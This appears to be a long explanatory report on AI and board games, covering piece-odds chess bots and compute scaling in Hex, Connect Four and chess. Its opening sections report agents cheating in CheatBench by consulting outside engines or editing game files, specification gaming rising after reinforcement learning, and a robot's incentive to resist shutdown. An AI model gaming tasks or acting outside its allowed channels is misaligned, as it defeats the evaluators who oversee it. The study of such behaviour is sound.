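The software that connects a model to its tools also affected the results. In board games, Claude Opus 5 never tried to win by acting outside the board when it ran in its developer's own software, but it did in 26% of games when it ran in a general-purpose alternative. Muse Spark's rate rose from 50% to 94% with the same change, while Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%. A rate measured in one set-up may therefore not apply in another.

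### How one sentence changed the rate

Phan and colleagues also repeated a chess test that Dean Valentine had published in September 2026. As in the earlier test, the agent plays Stockfish without being told so and has access to an engine. Valentine's prompt describes the aim as measuring the agent's ability to "beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". In a second version, Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, describing the aim as measuring the agent's chess ability "with other players".

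GPT-6 Astra asked the engine for help in 90% of its games with the original wording and in 15% with the new wording. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only twenty games, so Astra's true rate with the new wording could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%. But the range for the original wording is 70% to 97%, so the fall in Astra's rate is too large to be explained by chance.

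Phan and colleagues argue that no agent can beat the best engines by its own play, so the original sentence sets an impossible task and leaves the agent unsure what the evaluators want. The games were equally hard under both wordings because the opponent was always Stockfish. The original sentence may also have suggested a contest between algorithms, in which using one would be fair. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

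Prompt wording had a similarly large effect on older models. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a game of noughts and crosses to three language models, o1, o3-mini and r1, and asked each for its next action. The opponent was about to complete both diagonals and the model could block only one, so every legal move lost. The description also listed files the model could edit. With no further instruction, none of the models proposed editing them. When told that they always find a creative way to win, even when it looks hopeless, they proposed it in 63% to 81% of replies, depending on the model. There was no real game, so these figures measure only the actions the models proposed.

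Some agents try to cheat even when they could win by good play. CheatBench's own board games start from winnable positions, and four of the nine agents tried to cheat in at least half of them.

### Victory, forfeit or a different contest

In *What Is a Game?* (1967), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that winning at poker means gaining money only by means the rules permit. By this standard, nobody can win a game by cheating. Someone who takes the other players' chips while they are out of the room ends up with more money but has not won at poker.

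MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, discusses the logical incompatibility thesis, the view that a player can't win a game by cheating, and attributes its lasting influence to Suits. MacRae accepts that the thesis holds for some games but argues that it doesn't hold for sports. The rules of a sport don't make cheating impossible, and officials can't always detect and punish it, so cheaters sometimes win.

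Part of this disagreement is about which game the players are in. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes chess as a mathematical structure from chess in the real world. In logical chess, only the board and two players exist, and the rules can't be broken. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug them, or rearrange the pieces while they look away. These actions are impossible in logical chess, so a player who takes one is playing real-world chess, regardless of the recorded result.

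The evolved noughts-and-crosses player won by forfeit, without having to make five in a row, because the class counted its opponents' crashes as losses. An agent that takes an engine's advice in CheatBench may reach a won position using only legal moves, but it violates the expectation that it will choose the moves itself, and an organiser who found out could cancel the result. Kasparov would have had the weakest claim to a win if he had disabled Deep Blue mid-game, because play would have stopped and the organisers would probably have awarded the game to IBM.

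A player can also avoid losing a game by leaving it. When Malmqvist told the three models that they never even consider a losing move, they chose to end the session in 51% to 66% of replies. Quitting followed the instruction because every available move led to a loss, though most tournaments would score quitting as a loss too.

For a forecast, who records the result and whether they can reverse it matter more than whether it counts as a win. Tournament organisers can inspect the files afterwards and change the score. But if an agent gains something that nobody can take back, ruling later that it cheated makes no practical difference.

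The definition of winning also matters when designers set a system's goal. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to maximise the counter, it can add to it without playing. He suggests that designers define the goal by what they want to happen in the world. That would rule out this trick, but a robot that aims to win real games would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

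### What an outside action requires

The noughts-and-crosses case shows that acting outside the board doesn't always require broad competence. Evolution found the action through repeated trials, without understanding why it worked. Broad competence matters more when an agent has only one game in which to find the opportunity. A CheatBench agent has to recognise that a line in a settings file refers to a chess engine, and that the engine could help it win. A chess engine couldn't do this because it can't read the file.

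An agent also needs a channel through which its actions can affect things outside the game. Phan and colleagues deliberately provided one by letting agents send requests to other programs. Organisers can remove such tools, but they can't remove every channel, because each player must send its moves to the other. In the noughts-and-crosses contest, the moves served as the channel.

An agent that finds a channel may not use it, so the chance of an attempt is the chance of finding the channel multiplied by the chance of using it once found. An agent that finds the engine in 80% of games and uses it in half of those will attempt to cheat in 40% of games. An attempt rate of zero could mean that the agent never found the engine, or that it found the engine and didn't use it.

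Phan and colleagues separated the ability to notice a chance to cheat from the willingness to take it in some of their other tasks, though not in board games. Two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the planted clues less often than three newer agents did, and cheated less often when they found one. The newer agents thus appear both better at noticing such chances and more willing to take them.

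Training may be part of the reason. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) measured how often models take actions that score highly but that their developers or users did not intend. They compared four openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four took such actions more often after the training, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its task, or letting it give up, reduced the rate but not to zero. None of the tasks were board games, but they ranged from computer programming to customer service, so the increase is not confined to one kind of work.

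### Borrowing a narrow program's skill

The agents in CheatBench used their wider competence to reach a chess or Go engine, a much narrower program than themselves. Knowing about files and software didn't make them better at chess, but it let them get moves from a program that played better than they did. People do the same when they use specialised software at work.

Stockfish can't detect or report that its opponent is copying an engine's moves, but the agent doing the copying still depends on narrow skill to finish the game. This weakens the case for treating an outside win as a victory of general intelligence over narrow skill. If the agent follows the engine's advice throughout, both sides play at about the same strength, and the agent's better starting position should usually decide the result.

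## How much extra material offsets a gap in chess skill

With enough extra material, a weaker player can beat a far stronger one. Chess players even out lopsided matches by having the stronger player give odds, which means starting without one or more pieces. The handicap that produces an even score shows how much material offsets the gap in skill, provided neither player has any other advantage.

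### An amateur against Stockfish with pieces missing

In 2023 an amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100 played Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, at full strength after removing some of the engine's pieces. With all the pieces on the board, the Elo formula gives the amateur an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games.

With Stockfish's queen missing, the amateur won the first three games and lost only one of ten. With both bishops missing, each side won two games out of four. With a rook missing, the amateur lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, then played about 30 more before winning one. With only a knight missing, the amateur lost every time.

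The amateur planned to avoid large errors and exchange pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale a queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so the amateur's full set was worth 39 points and Stockfish's set, without the queen, 30. The amateur therefore began with 30% more material. If the players exchange all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18 and the advantage grows to 50%. Exchanges also leave Stockfish fewer pieces for tactics.

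This plan works badly with an extra rook, because rooks start the game shut in the corners. In the opening, the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by the time the extra rook could come into play, most of the amateur's lead was usually gone.

An even score in the two-bishop games means the bishops offset a rating gap of about 2,450 points. Four games are too few to establish that figure, but enough to rule out an expected score anywhere near one in 1.3 million. The same handicap is worth much less between weak players, who lose pieces by accident anyway. One grandmaster, who has often given odds, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 to a typical eight-year-old.

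The amateur concluded that a task becomes too hard at some level of material disadvantage, however intelligent the player. This was meant to rebut the argument that the details of a fight with a superior opponent don't matter because that opponent will find a way to win. If that were true, Stockfish would have won without its queen.

### What else differed between the players

One reader guessed that the amateur would win 1% of games against a queenless Stockfish, and felt cheated on learning that the amateur planned to exchange pieces. The reader had assumed ordinary 1100-level play. But the amateur, being a person, could recognise that this was a different kind of game and change strategy before the first move.

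Stockfish couldn't do the same. Its developers had trained and tuned it on ordinary chess, where in practice a side is never a queen down with every other piece on its starting square. Such a position can arise from the normal start, despite what the reader said, if a black knight captures the queen on its starting square and returns to its own while White moves a knight back and forth. But nobody plays like that, so the reader's point still holds.

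The experiment therefore set a more skilled, narrower player against a less skilled, more general amateur who had more pieces. If generality helped the amateur, offsetting the gap in skill alone would take more material.

Other readers objected to how Stockfish chooses its moves. Like an equilibrium strategy, it looks for the move that does best against the best reply, which is a poor guide when every move loses against perfect play. Stockfish will then pick the move that holds out longest against an opponent like itself, even when a slightly worse move would set a trap that an amateur would fall into. One reader had seen this in endings, where Stockfish's king runs away to delay a distant checkmate, which leaves the rest of its position undefended and makes the win easy for its opponent.

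Suppose a quiet move leaves an engine with a 5% chance of saving the game, whatever the reply. A trap leaves it with 1% if the opponent finds the right reply and 50% otherwise. If this opponent finds the right reply 60% of the time, the trap is worth

$$0.6\times 1\%+0.4\times 50\%=20.6\%$$

An engine that assumes the best reply compares 5% with 1% and plays the quiet move.

Choosing the trap is called exploitative play. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, points out that playing this way makes a player exploitable too, since someone who always throws paper to beat rock will lose to scissors. A trap carries a similar risk, and against another engine it would usually leave the player worse off.

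Strong human players gamble like this all the time when they are behind. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs Leela's odds-playing programs, reports in the forum thread *LeelaPieceOdds* (2024) that Hikaru Nakamura reached a blitz rating of about 2300 on another site while giving away his queen in every game. He always got at least a bishop or knight for it, so Kaufman counts the handicap as slightly less than a queen for a knight, which is about six points on the usual scale, the same as two bishops. Nakamura is much weaker than Stockfish at ordinary chess, yet he beat good players with a handicap at which Stockfish only broke even against the amateur.

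### Training a network to play a piece down

Volunteers from the Leela Chess Zero project have since dealt with both objections, though they were trying to make entertaining opponents. Their Leela odds bots play anyone on Lichess, and each starts without a particular piece or set of pieces.

The first versions used ordinary Leela networks with a setting called contempt, which adjusts the evaluation for a weaker opponent. This setting alone made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, put the queenless bot at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid rating scale, on which the amateur was rated 1600.

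The networks still had trouble with the positions themselves. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), play got worse as more pieces were missing, especially bishops. The network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected pawn weaknesses that the missing bishops could no longer cover. This is good evidence for the objection about training, because the network kept playing as it had learned to play with both bishops.

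The volunteers then began to train networks specially for odds. Kaufman and another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, describe the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. They start from an existing strong network, because starting from nothing would take millions of games. This network plays with a piece missing against a second network that imitates people, and the two never swap sides. By training on the results, the new network learns how to play one colour a piece down and how humans reply with the other colour. Early networks needed about 100,000 games, and later ones up to 500,000.

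Maia, one of the imitators, learned only from games between people on Lichess. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that Maia predicts the exact human move up to 53% of the time, compared with about 43% for Leela and 38% for Stockfish.

Training shifted the network's domain more than it widened it, so the resulting queen-odds network is at least as narrow as the one it started from. According to notune's *LeelaQueenOdds*, it rates the starting position without a queen as completely equal. That estimate is sensible against the human-like opponent it trained on, but it makes the network useless for analysing normal chess. The network also learned to play only as White, so to play Black the program has to swap the colours before consulting it.

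Two matches in which the bot played without a knight give a rough measure of the improvement. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat the ordinary network with contempt by six wins to two, with two draws. He had prepared by playing through more than 250 games and had set himself five rules, including exchanging queens and keeping the position simple. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, lost to a specially trained network by six wins to one, with seven draws. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) also gives the scores for the games played at three minutes plus two seconds a move. In these games the bot took 25% of the points from Navara and 80% from Liang, a difference of about 430 Elo points. There were only sixteen such games, and Navara's preparation may have helped him, so the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

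### Searching with a fallible opponent in mind

The new networks played worse if they searched for too long. Kaufman explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that "searching deeper just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless". A shallow search misses some of the replies a person would also miss, so the engine still rates the trap as worth trying. A deep search finds the refutation, and the engine goes back to the move that would last longest against Stockfish. The volunteers therefore limited the search to 800 positions per move when the queen was missing and 20,000 when a knight was.

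Another forum member objected that a correct search would assign probabilities to the opponent's moves and calculate the expected result. Kaufman agreed, but said nobody had yet found a better method for these games. The bots were using a better method within a month.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, describes the change, which affects only the opponent's turns. When it is the bot's turn, the search works as in AlphaZero. At the opponent's turn it starts out the same way. But once the search has visited such a position a fixed number of times, *L*, it freezes the proportions in which it has tried the replies. From then on it picks each reply *a* at random with probability

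$$p(a)=\frac{n_L(a)}{L}$$

where *n*_L(*a*) is the number of visits that reply had received when the limit was reached.

For the queen-odds network as White, notune recommends setting *L* to 40. If 24 of the first 40 visits in the trap described above went to the right reply and 16 to mistakes, the search would then keep giving the right reply a 60% probability. An ordinary search would move nearly all its later visits to the right reply, so its estimate for the trap would fall from 20.6% towards 1%. The frozen proportions keep the estimate near 20.6%, and any further searching goes into working out more exactly what follows each reply, without modelling an opponent who also thinks for longer.

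Like the search that beat KataGo, this method samples the opponent's replies instead of assuming good ones. The KataGo attackers could sample from KataGo's own network, but the odds bots rely on only a general model of how people play.

Joshi compared the two kinds of search with the queen missing, against the same fixed opponent each time:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
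|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi puts the gain against people online at about 150 Elo points, and notune puts it at 200 for the queen-odds bot. Later versions mix in some ordinary search at the opponent's turns, because a low limit sometimes made the bot blunder. Mcgowan says the search still eventually refutes its own tricks and stops trying them.

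### Grandmasters with an extra piece

Before Leela networks were specially trained for odds games, the best result by any engine giving knight odds to grandmasters at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move was Komodo Dragon's three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the first of these networks won fourteen games, drew two and lost two against Aleksandr Lenderman under the same conditions, in an unofficial match in the autumn of 2024.

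The bot did worse in slower games. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, played it eight times at knight odds, with an hour for each game and 30 seconds added per move. He won the first two games, lost one and drew five. The volunteers raised the bot's search limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000 after the first day, and it finished one point ahead over the remaining five games, though that could easily be luck. A day after the match ended, Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played the same bot with three minutes for each game and two seconds added per move, and lost by 8.5 to 0.5, according to the same forum thread.

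*Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) gives Nakamura's results at three of the handicaps. He drew the match at queen odds, played with very little time on the clock, and lost 14 to 2 at knight odds in blitz. In June 2025 he lost 9.5 to 4.5 to the rook-odds bot, having expected the larger handicap to help much more than it did.

The most careful test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Nineteen players met at a chess club, where the organisers could rule out cheating, and received prize money for wins and draws. Each player had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers, with up to twelve games at once on one machine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games at rook odds.

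The bot scored 71% of the points. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166 with FIDE, the international chess federation, so the Elo formula puts the bot at about 2320. Its results against the stronger half of the field corresponded to a higher rating, 2417. One reason is that the bot plays as if its opponent were good, so it often lets the game end in a draw by repetition when it is still behind. Weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on. Most of the players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

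Everyone who won a rook-odds game in Jerusalem had an accuracy score of at least 97%, where 100% means playing moves as good as Stockfish's. Some players lost with 90% or more. The bot kept the position complicated and reduced its deficit a little at a time. To win, it usually needed one serious error and a few small ones from its opponent, and it rarely won through a single obvious blunder.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore a bot over 30 consecutive blitz games. The bot played without its queen and the human without a knight. At three minutes a game the bot scored more than 86% against the strongest challengers, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. More than 400 games later, the American grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a score of 20 to 14, after a losing first day. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*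 (2026) adds that several other grandmasters didn't come close, and that beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average. The bot had no network trained for these odds, so it used one trained for rook odds.

### The rating that breaks even

The next table gives estimates of how strong a person must be to score 50% against the bots. Lichess ratings run well above FIDE ratings, so the two scales can't be compared directly. In the queen-for-knight challenge, for example, the bot's results corresponded to a rating of 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale and 2860 on the Lichess scale.

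| Leela's handicap | Human's time per game, plus time per move | Human rating that breaks even | Scale |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 2600 | FIDE |
| Knight | 45 minutes + 30 seconds | 2700 | FIDE |
| Knight | 5 minutes + 3 seconds | 3200 | Lichess blitz |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 2400 | FIDE |
| Rook | 45 minutes + 30 seconds | 2500 | FIDE |
| Rook | 5 minutes + 3 seconds | 3050 | Lichess blitz |
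| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 2900 | FIDE |
| Two knights | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 2000 | FIDE |
| Queen for knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | 2580 | FIDE blitz |
| Queen | 5 minutes + 3 seconds | 2550 | Lichess blitz |
| Queen | 1 minute | 3350 | Lichess bullet |

The figures for five-minute games date from March 2025, when Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, had a Lichess blitz rating of 3131. By those figures, no human would score 50% against the knight-odds bot at that speed. The two-knight figure is the least certain because it is based on five games and a guess that the young opponents were underrated.

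The amateur from 2023 had a Lichess blitz rating of about 1200 and won 90% of the games against Stockfish. The Elo formula predicts that the same person would score roughly one point in 2,400 games against the queen-odds bot, which is rated 2550. The formula is unreliable over such a wide gap, and slower games would help the human a great deal, but no plausible correction brings the score back to 90%.

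Material doesn't seem to convert into skill at a fixed rate. Leela Chess Zero's 2024 figures equate a point of material with roughly 70 Elo, and value a missing queen at 9 points, a pair of bishops at 7, a rook at 4.6 and a knight at 3. At that rate, going from a missing rook to a missing queen should lower the break-even rating by about 310 points, but the estimates for five-minute games differ by 500. Going from a knight to a rook should lower it by about 110, but the estimates for the slowest games differ by 200.

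These piece values help to explain the results against Stockfish, where the amateur found two bishops a far bigger help than a rook. Two bishops are worth 2.4 points more than a rook on this scale, but only one point more on the usual scale. After Jerusalem, Leela Chess Zero lowered the rook further, to about 4 when a knight is 3, on the grounds that the usual values describe the end of the game better than the beginning.

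### Thinking time as a resource

People who play the bots have more time as well as more pieces. Two days after the Benjamin match ended, a forum member complained that it should be described as knight odds plus hundred-to-one time odds. Kaufman replied that more time would only have hurt the bot, which was true of the search it used then.

Having more time to think helps the human a lot. At rook odds the bot scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses in blitz against players from the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2714. Its results correspond to a rating of 2909 in those games, compared with 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The handicap was the same and the bot moved quickly in both, so most of the difference of nearly 600 points probably comes from people playing better when they have more time. In ordinary chess, the same change in time control makes a difference of about 500 points.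 By these estimates, playing slow chess instead of blitz helps a strong player about three times as much as having an extra rook instead of an extra knight.

In games where players rated over 3000 at bullet chess had one minute for the whole game, the queen-odds bot won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. Kaufman says the best of these players win more games than they lose if they get one extra second per move or two minutes for the whole game.

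In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer since 1980, calls the blitz results close to meaningless because people make blind errors at that speed. He asks for games of at least half an hour. Kaufman answers that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, that cheating is harder to detect in slow games, and that one can take several hundred points off the bot's rating instead. That deduction is reasonable up to a point, but the most spectacular results still come from games in which people were short of time. Jerusalem is the better guide to what a rook is worth to someone who has time to think.

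### Who plays the bots, and who beats them

Most of the million-odd games on Lichess are casual, and the players choose the handicap themselves. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of these games, suggests that how people choose and play them may inflate the bot's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points. People who start winning move on to a harder handicap or stop, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Many copy the bot's quick pace although they have plenty of time. One commenter admits to resigning sooner than usual because the games don't count and the bot always accepts a rematch.

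A large enough handicap also always offsets the gap in skill. Another commenter, who had only ever played about fifteen normal games, lost repeatedly to the queen-odds bot. The same person won after about nine attempts when Leela instead started without its bishops and knights. Once most of Leela's pieces are gone, it can make so few threats that a patient beginner can check every one.

If the starting position is lost against perfect play, as everyone assumes it is for a bot missing its queen, the bot can't win or even draw unless the human makes a mistake. A stronger bot can only make such mistakes more likely. It might do this by adapting to the particular person, which none of the current bots can do because they model the opponent as an average over many players.

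The special training may have left gaps. In the thread about Nakamura's matches, Pablo Restrepo, an anti-computer chess enthusiast with a Lichess rating of 2082, posted three blitz games he had played against the rook-odds bot. He locked the position with a chain of pawns, then moved a knight or his king back and forth. All three games were drawn, the longest after 125 moves. Restrepo may have posted only his best results, and the bot readily accepts a repetition when it is behind. He was also a rook ahead and gave up any real attempt to win. But three draws are far more than you would expect from his rating, and he got them with the kind of blocked position that troubled engines twenty years ago.

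### How much of the amateur's success came from material

The amateur's win rate against a queenless Stockfish depended heavily on what Stockfish had been built to do. Leela's volunteers developed a version that also plays without its queen, and masters struggle to beat it in fast games. The volunteers changed the games it trained on and the replies it expected from its opponent, and it ran on a home computer.

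How much each change contributed is less clear. The special networks learned about missing pieces and human errors from the same games, so the comparison between Navara and Liang can't separate the two. Joshi's test comes closer to isolating the opponent's effect, because it changed only the search, and the win rate rose from at most 35% to 82%. The phantom bishops show that unfamiliar positions were also a problem, but not how many points were lost because of them. Nobody has trained Stockfish in the same way. Kaufman thinks it might be even better than Leela at giving odds, or that its assumption of best play might hold it back.

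None of this required the program to become more general. The amateur could adapt to a new kind of game in a few minutes, while Leela needed people to notice the problem and then hundreds of thousands of practice games. Generality gave the amateur an advantage while the engine was outside its domain, and retraining removed most of that advantage. Human players still have some of it, because they learn from playing a bot and the bot doesn't learn from playing them. Xiong said his many earlier games against the queen-odds bot helped him win the prize.

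The 2023 experiment correctly showed that enough extra material beats skill, but its estimate of how much is needed was far too low. The later matches give a better estimate for strong players with time to think: about a rook for someone rated 2400. This figure doesn't measure skill alone, because the person can study the opponent and the program is tuned to human weaknesses. The reader who complained about the original experiment suggested a cleaner one, in which Stockfish plays weakened copies of itself and only the pieces and the strength of play vary.

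## What more computing power buys between players of the same design

One way to measure the value of computing power, or compute, is to match programs of the same design that differ only in compute. Researchers have done this in several board games, and a simple formula describes the results over a wide range.

### Hex players with different amounts of compute

Andy Jones (2021) used Hex in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. The board can be any size, and the game never ends in a draw. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training.

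The best rating rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute until play was close to perfect, then levelled off. The same amount of compute produced weaker play on larger boards. This decline was regular enough for Jones to predict results on large boards from experiments on small ones, which needed less compute.

Doubling computing power is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so it adds roughly 150 Elo points. That gives an expected score of 70% against a player of the same design with half the computing power. Jones describes the win rate as roughly two thirds.

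### The number-drawing model

To explain that figure, Jones gives a toy model and credits it to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and whoever draws the highest number wins.

Suppose player 1 draws *C*₁ numbers and player 2 draws *C*₂, all from the same distribution and with no ties. Each of the *C*₁ + *C*₂ numbers is equally likely to be the highest, and player 1 holds *C*₁ of them. Player 1 therefore wins with probability

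$$P_1=\frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2}$$

A player with twice its opponent's compute wins 2/3 of the time (67%). With ten times the compute it wins 10/11 of the time (91%), and with a hundred times, 100/101 (99%).

Economists use the same formula for lobbying, patent races and wars. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) describes one way to derive it from a research competition. Each firm pays for independent experiments, each experiment produces an idea of random value, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. A firm that runs two thirds of the experiments has a two-thirds chance of winning.

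The analogy with board games is loose, since a trained program doesn't draw complete strategies at random and play the best one. But the model does capture an important feature of the Hex results, that the chances of winning depend only on the ratio between the players' compute. A player with 20 units of compute against 10 has the same chances as one with 20 million against 10 million.

### How the advantage varies between games

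Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for the same pattern in two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. The researchers trained AlphaZero players with networks of different sizes, repeated each training run six times, and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players.

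Ratings again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but less steeply than in Hex. A more general formula covers all these games:

$$P_1=\frac{C_1^{\alpha}}{C_1^{\alpha}+C_2^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent α measures how strongly compute affects the result. In the number-drawing model, α is 1. A player with ten times its opponent's compute has an advantage of 400α Elo points, so the 500 points in Hex correspond to an α of 1.25. Neumann and Gros estimated about 1.3 from the same data. They found 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago, and 0.37 for Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds.

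The table shows expected scores calculated from these exponents, not match results. The last column gives the compute advantage a player would need to score 90%.

| Game | α | 2× compute | 10× compute | 100× compute | Advantage needed for 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number-drawing model | 1 | 67% | 91% | 99.0% | 9× |
| Hex | 1.25 | 70% | 95% | 99.7% | 6× |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 93% | 54× |
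| Oware | 0.37 | 56% | 70% | 85% | 380× |

In the toy model, a low exponent means that each extra unit of compute lets a player draw fewer extra numbers than the one before. A Connect Four player with ten times the compute draws only about 3.5 times as many numbers.

It isn't clear why the exponents differ so much. Neumann and Gros suggest that the difference may come from the games or from the networks, since the larger networks in the Hex study were deeper and wider while theirs were only wider. The Oware figure is the least reliable because the largest networks for that game failed to train properly.

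The formula also assumes that each player uses its compute efficiently. In Connect Four and Pentago, a player with ten times the compute should use a network about four times as large and stop training that network long before it stops improving.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), a follow-up by the same two researchers, partially explains the power laws. If every position allowed seven moves and players chose at random, the starting position would occur in every game, each position after one move in one game in seven, and each position after two moves in one game in 49. The hundredth most common position would therefore occur very roughly a hundredth as often as the most common one. Real self-play games showed a similar pattern. The networks learned common positions best, and larger networks made smaller errors. This fits the idea that extra capacity lets a network learn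 rarer positions, but no complete theory yet links position frequencies to ratings.

### Trading training for thinking time

A program can use compute for training, which is done once, or for search, which is repeated on every move. Jones found that a Hex player with ten times as much training compute could keep the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. For example, a network trained with 1 unit of compute and searching 1,500 positions per move would play about as well as one trained with 10 units and searching 100.

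Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiment and found that the amount of search that extra training can replace depends on the level of play. Among weak players, ten times the training replaced about 40 times the search. Among strong players, it replaced only about five times the search, because larger networks alone could not reach perfect play. At perfect play, neither could replace the other, and a player needed a minimum amount of both.

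Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured the effect of thinking time alone by rating a single trained chess network at several search limits. Each match was 100 games against Stockfish 13, which also had a fixed search limit. The final training run cost about $43 in rented hardware.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above | Expected score against the row above |
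|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2,456 | | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 69% |

Each further tenfold increase in search helped less. This may be partly because the program examined several positions at once at the two highest search limits, which is faster but can make a search less effective.

Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth as many parameters to imitate the original. With 100,000 searches per move, the small network reached 2,873, about the same as the original with 1,000. Even if each of its searches took only a thirteenth as much compute, it used about seven times as much per move.

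In language models, extra computation while answering can replace training compute at comparable rates. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that a model with a tenth of the training compute had to generate about 14 times as much text to reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times as much computation while answering often helps as much as three to ten times the pre-training.

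### When play is nearly perfect

In a game with a best possible strategy, the advantage from extra compute must eventually run out. The toy model shows this if the players roll ordinary dice instead of drawing from an unlimited range, and ties count as half a win. A player with 50 rolls has a 99.99% chance of getting at least one six. An opponent with 5,000 rolls can't beat a six, so having a hundred times as many rolls gives it almost no advantage.

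Neumann and Gros could check this in Connect Four because a program exists that plays it perfectly. Ratings followed the trend until the players were within about 10 Elo points of the perfect program, after which larger networks no longer helped. No perfect program exists for chess or Go, so how far the trend could continue in those games is unknown.

A win rate can also level off while strength keeps growing. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that strength may have no upper limit, but a win rate against a fixed opponent can't exceed 100%. Suppose α is 1, one program plays as well as a human champion, and a second program has ten times as much compute as the first. The first scores 50% against the champion and the second scores 91%. If both then get a thousand times as much compute, they score 99.9% and 99.99%. Their results against the champion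 are now almost the same, but the program with more compute still scores 91% against the other.

### Errors that both players share

Two programs trained by the same method are likely to share some errors. More search does not necessarily remove them. Suppose a program misjudges a position by a fixed amount *b*, and each look at the position adds a random error of typical size σ. After averaging *n* independent looks, the expected squared error is

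$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With *b* = 0.2 and σ = 1, a hundred looks give 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and ten thousand give 0.04 + 0.0001 = 0.0401. The extra looks remove nearly all the random error but leave the fixed error unchanged.

Real search can do better, because it may reach positions where the game is over or where the network's evaluation is accurate. But it has to search deep enough to reach them, and KataGo still lost most of its games to the ring attack at ten million visits per move.

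Matches between programs of the same design may never reveal such an error, since neither side knows how to exploit it. Neumann and Gros acknowledge that ratings can mislead when all the players use similar strategies. To check this, they re-rated their Connect Four players using only games involving the perfect program or deliberately weakened versions of it. Strength grew with network size at almost the same rate as before. This suggests that the trend holds against those opponents, but none of them had trained to find the players' weaknesses, as the KataGo attackers had.

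Training can also make an error worse. In an earlier version of the chess program, Braun reduced compute by leaving the last part of very long games out of training and searching less in those positions. The program then often failed to win endings in which it was ahead, so more games reached the length limit. It labelled these unfinished games with estimates from a shallow search and learned from those labels, which made it even worse at finishing games. At worst, more than a third of new training positions had such labels. Running the same procedure with more compute would have produced more bad labels. The program recovered after Braun restored the endings to training and searched the final positions fully, though other changes made at the same time may have helped.

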